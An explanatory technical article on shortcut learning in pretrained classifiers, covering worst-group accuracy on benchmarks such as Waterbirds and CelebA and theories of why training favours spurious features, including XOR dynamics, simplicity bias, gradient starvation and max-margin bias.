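# Shortcut learning in pretrained models: features that work on average and fail on the worst cases

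## What a shortcut is and how an average score hides it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model bases its answers on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. For example, an image classifier may answer "cow" because it detects grass, if most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass. It will label most cows correctly but fail on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers such failures from computer vision, language processing, game-playing programs and hiring software, and argues that they are symptoms of a single problem. The problem is easy to miss because developers usually judge a model by the share of test examples it gets right. If the test cows also stand on grass, a model that detects grass will score almost as well as one that recognizes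 cows.

The usual historical example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not, and he also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He was responding to a slight, involuntary change in the questioner's posture as the taps reached the right number. More of the usual exhibitions would not have revealed this, because the questioner stood in plain view and knew the answer.

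### Pretrained models and their representations

Many models in use today are pretrained. Developers first train a large neural network on broad data (over a million labelled photographs, say, or the text of English Wikipedia), and they or others then reuse it for narrower tasks. They mainly reuse the network's way of turning an input into a list of numbers, called a representation. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) writes a classifier as two functions applied in sequence. A feature extractor $e$ turns the input $x$ into a representation $e(x)$ of $d$ numbers, and a classifier head $c$ turns those numbers into a score for each possible answer. In ResNet-50, an image network common in this literature, $d$ is 2,048.

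Fine-tuning trains the pretrained network further on examples of the new task, which usually changes both $e$ and $c$. Zero-shot use skips this training. For instance, a model that has learned to match pictures with captions can sort bird photographs by whether each one better matches "landbird" or "waterbird".

A linear probe tests what information a representation contains. It is a simple classifier, trained with $e$ frozen, that computes a weighted sum of the representation's $d$ numbers. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used one to check whether a dataset of animal and plant pictures from Asia and Europe was free of a usable shortcut. The probe predicted the continent from the representations no better than chance. If it had done better, that would have shown that the representations contained information about the continent,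 but not that a classifier for animals and plants would use it.

### The ladder of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues explain shortcuts with a toy problem. They trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When location no longer indicated the category, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use location instead of appearance.

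Any classifier amounts to a decision rule, and Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules by which tests they pass.

1. Some rules fail on the training pictures themselves. "Answer 'star' wherever there is a white pixel" is one, because moons contain white pixels too.
2. Others fit the training pictures and fail on fresh pictures from the same source. This is overfitting. A lookup table of the training pictures would be the extreme case.
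3. Shortcuts pass on fresh pictures from the same source and fail when the conditions change. Location is one such rule. Counting white pixels is another, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
4. The intended rule, here the shape, still works on stars and moons that have moved or changed size.

Neither the training data nor a test set from the same source (called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed) can separate the shortcut from the intended rule. That requires a test under changed conditions, called an "out-of-distribution" test. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the same researchers, points out that location and shape both solve the training set, so nobody has grounds to expect the network to use shape rather than location. Only the people who set the task prefer shape. The model's design also matters. A convolutional network, which applies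 the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have learned the location shortcut.

An intended feature, as Geirhos and colleagues call it, is a property of the input that makes the answer right, such as the shape of the bird. Most later papers call it a core feature. A shortcut feature is a property that the model uses and that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. The statistical link between such a property and the answer is a spurious correlation.

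Formal definitions are less settled, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no common one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes splitting the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer $y$ that the core part lacks; in deployment it carries none:

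$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}.$$

Shortcut learning is then reliance on $z_{\text{spurious}}$. This definition is narrower than ordinary usage. If a bird's shape fully determines its label, the background adds no information beyond the shape, even during training, so the definition doesn't count the background as spurious even though networks still use it.

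### Scoring by group

To find a shortcut in the scores, somebody has to suspect it first. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out the bookkeeping that much later work follows. Every example has a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, the suspected shortcut. A group $g$ consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Let $n_g$ be the number of test examples in group $g$, $n$ the total, and $f(x)$ the model's answer. Then

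$$\text{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy weights each group by its size. Standard training does the same with errors: it minimises the average error over the training examples (the technical name is empirical risk minimisation), so a small group has little pull.

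Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest the model's average accuracy can fall if it later meets the same groups in different proportions, provided that the examples inside each group stay of the same kind. With proportions $q_g$, the average accuracy is $\sum_g q_g \text{Acc}_g$, which can't be lower than the lowest $\text{Acc}_g$. Sagawa and colleagues give the argument in terms of loss, the penalty for errors, where the worst case is a maximum.

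### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to make the problem visible. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other birds are labeled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds with each label appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the full counts.

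| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

*Just Train Twice* (2021) calls landbirds on land and waterbirds on water the majority groups, and the mismatched birds the minority groups. A rule that classifies each image by its background alone gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it gets every image in both minority groups wrong.

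Real networks can come close to this caricature. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 by standard training and stopped after one pass through the data, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group. After 300 passes, it reached 97.3% and 60.0%. It had evidently learned a good deal about birds, but it still got four in ten wrong in the worst group. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports that another model, tested on birds against land backgrounds, got 97.3% of landbirds right and 56.5% of waterbirds.

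These failures barely change the average because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set. At those proportions, a model that got every one of them wrong would lose 1.2 points of average accuracy.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. Unlike the training set, the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, because otherwise the rare groups would have too few test images to measure accuracy. The background-only rule therefore gets exactly half of the test images right (2,897 of 5,794). To account for the even split, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the rule's average back to 95%. Averages from different papers may not be comparable. For standard training, Gourabathina and colleagues report 84.1% on average and 69.1% in the worst group, which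 is a much lower average than Sagawa's but a higher worst-group accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the two papers weight the groups differently.

Caltech, which distributes the original bird photographs, warns that some of them also appear in ImageNet, a photograph collection that developers use to pretrain many image networks. The pretraining data for these networks may therefore include some of the test birds on their natural backgrounds.

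### Three more datasets

Three other datasets come up nearly as often. In CelebA, the model must tell blond hair from dark in celebrity portraits. The suspected shortcut is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The suspected shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which is much more common in the contradictions. In CivilComments, the model must sort online comments into toxic and harmless, and the suspected shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. The version in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) has sixteen groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

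Models trained in the standard way are less accurate on the worst group than on average on CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Gourabathina and colleagues measured 85.4% and 63.2% on CivilComments.

A gap does not prove that the suspected feature caused it. A group can be hard for other reasons. Bell and colleagues tried to separate the two by training each model twice, once in the standard way and once with small groups weighted up so that the shortcut pays less. They then compared how much probability each version gave to the correct labels in the worst group:

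$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{standard model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. They found a $K$ of 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI. MultiNLI also failed their check that a benchmark should rank training methods much as similar benchmarks do. So low accuracy on MultiNLI's worst group may be at least partly due to something other than negation words. Negation words probably still play a role, since Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy on that group from 66.4% to 77.7% with a training method aimed at the worst group. Waterbirds and CelebA provide more direct evidence about shortcuts than MultiNLI does.

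### When it is right to use the correlation

A model can be right to use a correlated feature. Suppose that landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, that the background matches the bird 95% of the time, that a classifier can read the bird's shape correctly in 80% of blurred photographs, and that the two cues err independently. If the shape in a blurred photograph suggests a waterbird, at odds of 4 to 1, and the background suggests a landbird, at odds of 19 to 1, the combined odds are 19 to 4 for a landbird, a probability of 83%. The best possible classifier would therefore follow the background. If the photograph is sharp enough to make the shape reading 99% reliable, the odds become 99 to 19 for a waterbird, and the classifier should follow the shape. Where birds appear on land and water at random, it should ignore the background.

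*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) describes the general case: where the core features are noisy or not expressive enough, even the optimal model needs spurious features to reach the best accuracy. This is why Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, do not count all use of a shortcut feature as a fault. They subtract what an ideal classifier would do:

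$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

The subtraction is possible because they generate the data themselves and can work out the optimal classifier. With natural photographs nobody knows $\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$ exactly.

Hermann and colleagues also distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability, two properties that earlier work tended to conflate. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data. For a feature $z$ whose sign points to one of two labels, it is the probability $\Pr(y = \text{sign}(z))$; the background in Waterbirds has a predictivity of 0.95. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input and use it. An ideal classifier would rely only on the statistics, so they call it a bias when a model favors a less predictive feature because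 it is more available. Consistent with this, *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) found that in medical and ordinary images, spurious features damaged performance on new data only when they were easier for the model to learn than the core features.

The 6.7% on Waterbirds is still a failure, but "it uses the background" is too vague a criticism of a model. The specific problem is either that the model relies on the background more than the evidence warrants, or that its developers have deployed it where the correlation no longer holds.

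### The worst of the groups somebody named

Worst-group accuracy is also an average, taken over one group. A model with 90% accuracy in its worst group still fails on a tenth of that group, and the score doesn't show that the model can withstand inputs chosen to make it fail. Adversarial examples are images changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to flip the model's answer, and they exist for inputs the model otherwise classifies correctly. Geirhos and colleagues treat them as worst-case tests for a particular model, a far harsher standard than worst-group accuracy.

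Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose nobody had recorded the backgrounds in the bird data, so that the only groups were the two labels. At the training proportions, the background-only rule would get 3,498 of 3,682 landbirds and 1,057 of 1,113 waterbirds right, or 95.0% of each. Its worst-group accuracy would then be 95%, which hides the shortcut. The same problem occurs with real data. In the CivilComments model of *Fisher-Glass Learning*, accuracy was 60.1% on harmless comments that mention Muslims and 44.0% on harmless comments that mention Black people. A list of identities that left out Black people would have given the same model a better score. In clinical data, where nobody can list every relevant kind of patient in advance, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reported accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92 across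 subgroups identified by a search, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across the usual recorded subgroups. Part of the wider spread may reflect how common the condition was in each subgroup.

Naming more groups tends to lower the measured worst-group accuracy, because the minimum of many noisy numbers is lower than a typical one. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group, and each group has 100 test examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 76% with four independent groups and about 73% with sixteen, although no group is really worse than another. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes this argument in general form and suggests averaging over the few worst groups instead of taking the single lowest. Small groups increase the noise. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so a score of 41.1% there means 74 right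 answers, with a standard error of nearly 4 points. That error is too small to explain a gap of more than 50 points, but it matters for claims that one method beats another by two or three.

Researchers amplify the noise further when they try many prompts, the instructions they give a language model, and keep the one with the best score. Even if no prompt is really better, the winner will show some gain by luck. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), this lucky gain on three benchmarks was 2.9 to 3.5 times as large for the worst-group score as for accuracy on the whole test (both balanced between the labels).

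Gourabathina and colleagues prove a related limit for training methods that minimise the worst error over a list of named groups. Any population with at least two groups contains at least one whose omission from the list has one of two results. Either the model from standard training already minimises the worst error over the remaining groups, so the method need not improve on it, or some model that minimises that error does worse on the omitted group than the standard model does. The proof does not show that every omitted group suffers, or which one will.

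## Theory: why training favours the easier feature

In Waterbirds the bird alone determines the label, so a network could in principle ignore the background and classify every image correctly. Theorists have tried to explain why standard training so often produces networks that rely on the background instead. They study small networks trained on synthetic data, which lets them define the core and shortcut features exactly and track the weights during training. They mostly agree that networks come to rely more on the shortcut feature early in training, but disagree about why this happens and why it persists once the network has had time to learn the core feature too.

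### The XOR model

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows one such network from its random starting weights to its final accuracy on each group. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label, $y = -x_1x_2$, is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two numbers, so it is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third number agrees with the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases, and the remaining numbers are random noise. The core feature is the relation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the possible shortcut is $x_3$.

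With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1,000 inputs, the rule "copy the third number" gets the 900 majority inputs right and the 100 minority inputs wrong, so its accuracy is 90% on average and 0% on the minority group. The rule $-x_1x_2$ gets all 1,000 right, so an ideal classifier would gain nothing from the shortcut here, unlike with the blurred bird photographs.

The network has two layers:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x).$$

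Each of the $p$ hidden units takes a weighted sum of the input, sets it to zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by an outer weight $a_j$. The sign of $f(x)$ is the network's answer. Four hidden units are enough to compute XOR perfectly.

Stochastic gradient descent trains the network in small steps, each adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on a batch of examples. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends on the margin $m = y f(x)$, which is positive for a right answer and grows with the network's confidence in the correct label. Each example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 when the margin is 0, about 0.02 when it is 4 and about 0.98 when it is −4.

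At the start of training all margins are near zero, so all examples contribute about equally to the gradient, and the weights change according to how well each input number agrees with the label on average. For $x_3$ the average of $y x_3$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The corresponding averages for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are zero, because neither alone carries any information about the label. The network can learn the core feature only through the bend at zero in its hidden units' activation function, which gives a much weaker signal.

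A hidden unit supports the shortcut if its outer weight and its weight on $x_3$ have the same sign. About half the units start with opposite signs, which training corrects first and very quickly.

Then the shortcut feature grows exponentially. Once the signs agree, a larger outer weight speeds up the growth of the inner one and vice versa. If $u$ is the size of a unit's weight on $x_3$, $\theta$ the size of the starting weights and $\eta$ the learning rate (the size of the steps), each step increases $u$ by an amount proportional to $\eta(u + \theta)$. The weights for the core feature also grow exponentially, but the constant push that starts this growth is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms, or 100 with 10,000 coordinates. The core feature is therefore far behind at this stage, although nothing suppresses it.

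Suppression happens in the last and longest phase. The network now relies almost entirely on $x_3$, so majority inputs have a large positive margin and minority inputs have a negative one of about the same size. The network could still learn about $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the majority inputs, but their margin is already so large that they contribute very little gradient. Each minority input contributes a large gradient, but there are too few of them to have much effect on training.

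LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after roughly $(\log d)/\eta$ steps, with high probability,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C}$$

for a constant $C$. As $d$ grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0, so the network ends up as the copying rule. It isn't too small for the task, and it hasn't seen too little data. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that a network of this kind learns XOR from about as many examples when there is no shortcut.

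The theorem holds for a two-layer network with small random starting weights, trained on inputs made of +1s and −1s. Training is online, meaning that every step uses fresh examples. The share of exceptions must be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so exceptions have to become rarer as inputs get longer. The theorem describes the network at only one point in training, so it doesn't establish what happens if training continues.

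### When exceptions stay common

Real datasets have a fixed share of exceptions, such as 5% in Waterbirds. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for datasets like this, but some arithmetic shows why the result could be different.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the network relies on the shortcut alone, so that majority inputs have margin $m$ and minority inputs have margin $-m$. The shortcut weight grows as long as the majority's total pull, $0.9/(1+e^{m})$, exceeds the minority's, $0.1/(1+e^{-m})$. It stops growing at $m = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, where each majority input pulls with force 0.1 and each minority input with force 0.9, so both totals are 0.09. Both groups still pull towards the core feature, because it is right for both, so the core feature's weight can catch up.

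In simulations with 100 coordinates and ten hidden units, several units picked up the XOR relation around step 500 when $\lambda$ was large enough. The network also kept the shortcut, using one set of units for the core feature and another for the shortcut. This matters for attempts to repair a model by retraining only its last layer, which can work only if the representation contains the core feature.

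For a single idealised unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculate when the core feature overtakes the shortcut, measuring time as learning rate times number of steps:

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma}/s_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $s_0$ is the initial strength of the core feature. With $s_0 = 0.001$, the overtaking comes at $\tau \approx 18$ for $\lambda = 0.1$ and at $\tau \approx 84$ for $\lambda = 0.01$. Rarer exceptions mean a longer wait, and a developer who stops early gets a model that relies on the shortcut. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues also did far better on its worst group after long training than after one pass. The resemblance is loose, however, since that network was pretrained and saw the same images again and again.

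### Large eigenvalues

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) reach a related conclusion by a different method in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, is a table that records, for every pair of training examples, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In an extremely wide network, this table barely changes during training, so the whole training process can be solved mathematically.

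The table has eigenvectors $v_i$, which are patterns of answers across the training set, and each has an eigenvalue $\kappa_i$. One pattern might be close to "+1 for every picture with water in it, −1 for the rest". If the outputs start at zero and the loss is squared error, the error along each pattern shrinks at its own rate:

$$\langle v_i,\, y - f_t\rangle = e^{-\eta\kappa_i t}\,\langle v_i,\, y\rangle,$$

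where $y$ is the list of labels and $f_t$ the list of outputs at time $t$. Patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first.

To find out which features have large eigenvalues, Lim and colleagues study a linear network on clustered data. Here is a small example that uses their formulas. Each input is a point in the plane. 95% of the inputs lie around two centres on the horizontal axis, at +1 (label +1) and −1 (label −1). The other 5% lie around two centres on the vertical axis, labelled in the same way. The horizontal position plays the part of the shortcut and the vertical position that of the core feature. If every cluster has variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction and a share $\pi$ of the inputs lies along an axis, the eigenvalue for that axis is $\kappa = \sigma^2 + \pi$, and the weight the trained network gives it is $\pi/(\sigma^2+\pi)$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$:

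| | Shortcut axis | Core axis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training inputs | 95% | 5% |
| Eigenvalue | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Share learned at $\eta t = 2$ | 91% | 45% |
| Weight after full training | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy on inputs along this axis | 97% | 66% |

The network learns the shortcut four times as fast as the core feature and ends up with almost five times as much weight on it. Average accuracy is 96%, but an input that scored +1 on the shortcut and −1 on the core feature would get an output of 0.79 − 0.17 = 0.62, so the shortcut would determine the prediction.

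The lasting imbalance depends on the spread of the clusters. With $\sigma^2 = 0.001$ the weights would be nearly equal, at 0.999 and 0.980. When clusters overlap, reducing errors in one group increases them in another, and minimising the average loss favours the bigger group. Equal weights would give 92% accuracy in both groups, which is far better for the small group but lowers the average. So in this example the lasting reliance on the shortcut comes from the objective, while the difference in speed comes from the training process.

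Lim and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on Waterbirds. It correctly classified 93% of waterbirds on water and 47% of waterbirds on land. They measured how closely different labellings of the training images matched the patterns with large eigenvalues. This measure is a version of what Hermann and colleagues call availability. The labelling "waterbird only if on water" matched those patterns better than the true labelling did. This is weaker support than the linear theory might suggest, because they chose that labelling by looking at the network's own predictions, and because on Waterbirds with the usual cross-entropy loss the difference averaged 0.015 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.045.

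### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In the XOR model the shortcut is also the simpler feature, since a straight cut separates its two values. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) attributes the preference for shortcuts to simplicity itself. It defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best accuracy possible from that feature. A feature whose positive values all lie to the right of its negative ones needs one piece. If positives and negatives alternate in five bands along a line, the feature needs four.

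In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. Shuffling all the banded features among the test examples did not change the networks' accuracy, but shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance, even when there were 249 banded features. Four standard image networks showed the same preference on pictures that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck. They classified the pictures perfectly using only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

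In a further experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the banded features still predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway and scored about 95% on new data from the same source. Without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%. So a preference for simplicity can lower average accuracy as well as accuracy on the minority group.

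These results depend on features whose simplicity the experimenters control. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because "feature" had no general and rigorous definition. They supply one for networks with one hidden layer. Defining simplicity by the number of straight pieces gives little guidance for natural photographs, because nobody has counted the pieces needed to tell a forest from a lake or a gull from a sparrow. Shah and colleagues themselves only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are simple.

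Gradient starvation is one explanation for why the other features never catch up. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow a network's learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed it into a theory of networks trained with cross-entropy. As in the last phase of the XOR model, once the network can use one feature to classify most examples correctly with a good margin, those examples contribute little to the gradient, so the network has little signal for learning the remaining features.

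In one experiment in that paper, a small change in the data was enough to make a network ignore one of its two input coordinates. The network, which had 500 hidden units, first learned to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the clouds were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just fit between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training or a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

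Formally, feature 1 starves feature 2 if a stronger feature 1 leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature 2:

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d s_1^2} < 0,$$

where $s_1$ is the strength of feature 1 and $z_2^*$ the final response to feature 2. *Gradient Starvation* proves this for a very wide network with two classes and two features, when feature 1 is the stronger and the data couple the two. It also proposes a remedy, spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on large outputs to the loss. No example can then reach a huge margin, so all of them keep pulling. On CelebA the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%, after separate tuning of the penalty for each hair colour.

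The penalty does not remove the shortcut. In a test with coloured digits, where colour predicted the correct label in training but the wrong one at test time, the penalised network still learned the colours. Its predictions from colour were less confident, and the digit's shape could override them. Starvation therefore mostly explains what happens after the shortcut is ahead, because in the XOR model the shortcut takes the lead before starvation begins.

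### Skews in the training set

Linear classifiers can use a shortcut even when the core feature is just as simple and more reliable, so simplicity and reliability do not fully explain why shortcuts win. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows this on tasks where the core features determine the label through a straight boundary, and the shortcut takes only two values and is sometimes wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the classifiers' use of the shortcut to two properties of the training data.

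One is a geometric skew. Among all the linear classifiers that fit the data with a margin of at least 1, long training on cross-entropy tends towards the one with the smallest weights, the max-margin classifier. Fitting more examples through the core features takes larger weights, presumably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. It can therefore be cheaper to handle the majority group with the shortcut and use the core features only for the few exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority group through the core features alone, divided by the size needed to fit everyone that way. For a shortcut with values ±1, its weight $w$ satisfies

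$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. If $r = 0.9$, it is at most 0.11.

The other is a statistical skew, which concerns the time training takes. Even where the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, the first steps of training give the shortcut weight because it agrees with most labels. Later steps reduce that weight, relative to the core feature's, only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Going from $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ only halves this relative weight.

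To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each image in a dataset, one in which an added feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They copied the agreeing versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying an example doesn't change which classifiers fit the data or how large their weights must be, so the geometry stayed the same. Yet networks trained on the copied set relied on the added feature more than networks trained on the balanced set, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

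### The preference for large margins

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes shortcut learning mainly to the max-margin classifier. Its training data contain a core coordinate that equals the label, a shortcut coordinate that agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and 298 coordinates of noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but it classified fewer than 40% of the test examples correctly, because the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of them. Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut agreed with the label (the majority group in training) and 30% on examples where it did not (the minority group).

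The cause is again that training favours small weights. To give every example a margin of 1 through the core coordinate, the model needs a weight of 1, whose square is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1, whose square is 0.01, gives the majority group the same margin. The shortcut alone misclassifies the exceptions, but the training set is finite, and the model can recognise each exception by its random noise. If there are few exceptions and many noise coordinates, this also takes only small weights. With ten exceptions among 1,000 examples and 3,000 noise coordinates, a rough calculation puts the sum of all the squared weights at about 0.04, compared with 1 for the core coordinate. The model has in effect learned the shortcut and memorised the exceptions, so it fits the training set perfectly and fails on new exceptions.

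Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut is large enough, exceptions to it are few and there are many noise coordinates. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples. They also prove that a classifier with the same margin on every example would use only the core feature in this task, again with fewer weights than examples. They therefore tested several losses that discourage large margins, and each had higher worst-group accuracy than standard training on all three datasets. The best results were 80.5% against 70.8% on Waterbirds, 82.8% against 72.8% on CelebA and 69.9% against 60.1% on CivilComments, averaged over two runs.

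The standard-training figure for CelebA is more than 30 points above the one that Sagawa and colleagues measured. Puli and colleagues chose the learning rate and the weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) to do well on the worst group. On CelebA, those two settings alone shifted that group's accuracy by more than 20 points, so results for "standard training" can vary widely. Puli and colleagues suspect that high values of these settings keep margins from growing.

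### Testing the explanations against each other

Several of these results fit one explanation but not another. In the data of Puli and colleagues, both features need only one straight piece in the decision boundary, so simplicity as Shah and colleagues define it can't explain the preference for the shortcut. Max-margin theory can explain that preference, but not the copying experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues, because copies leave the max-margin classifier unchanged. Memorised exceptions play no part in the XOR theorem, where the network never sees a training example twice.

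Spectral decoupling is poor evidence for deciding between the starvation and margin explanations. It was developed from the starvation theory, but Puli and colleagues count it among their margin-controlling losses. They point out that it also works on their linear data, where an assumption of the starvation proof fails, which favours their explanation in that case. On CelebA, both theories predict that spectral decoupling will help.

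Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. They prove that in a linear network, as the penalty on outputs becomes very strong, the solution approaches the squared-error solution, apart from its overall scale. Squared error doesn't reward ever larger margins, yet it still favours the shortcut in their clustered data.

This is consistent with the theorems of Puli and colleagues. In their data the core coordinate equals the label exactly, so with more examples than weights, the only solution that minimises squared error puts all the weight on the core feature. In the data of Lim and colleagues, the clusters spread out and the core feature is noisy, so the best fit itself favours the larger group. Controlling margins removes the whole shortcut only if the core feature is clean; otherwise part of it remains.

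The experiments on real images are harder to reconcile. Lim and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified about 82% of the Waterbirds test images correctly whether it was trained with cross-entropy, squared error or the penalty, while Puli and colleagues gained almost ten points on the worst group. The two studies measured different things, and Lim and colleagues used one fixed penalty strength, while Puli and colleagues tuned theirs. Even the tuned models got about a fifth of the worst group wrong, so large margins look like a real but partial cause. Nagarajan and colleagues had already concluded that no single mechanism explains these failures even in the simplest tasks, and the later work supports that conclusion.

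### From small networks to large pretrained ones

The proofs for small models show that reliance on a shortcut doesn't require bad labels, scarce data, a weak network or a core feature that is hard to read. Each proof removes at least one of these conditions, and the model still relies on the shortcut. The proofs also suggest experiments that vary how rare the exceptions are, how strongly the shortcut registers in the input, and how long training lasts.

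These theories are much less useful for predicting what a particular large model will do. Two-layer networks can't show how shortcut learning is distributed across the layers of a deep network, for instance. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared deep networks trained on skewed and on clean data and found that shortcut learning was spread through the whole network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers mostly by losing the core feature.

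Most of the theory also assumes one core feature and one shortcut, whereas real data contain many of both. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds and trained a network from scratch, it first classified every picture as a landbird, because landbirds were the more common class. It began to rely on the background only later. Their eigenvalue measure rated the background as less available than the true label early in training, so it failed to identify the shortcut that the network eventually used.

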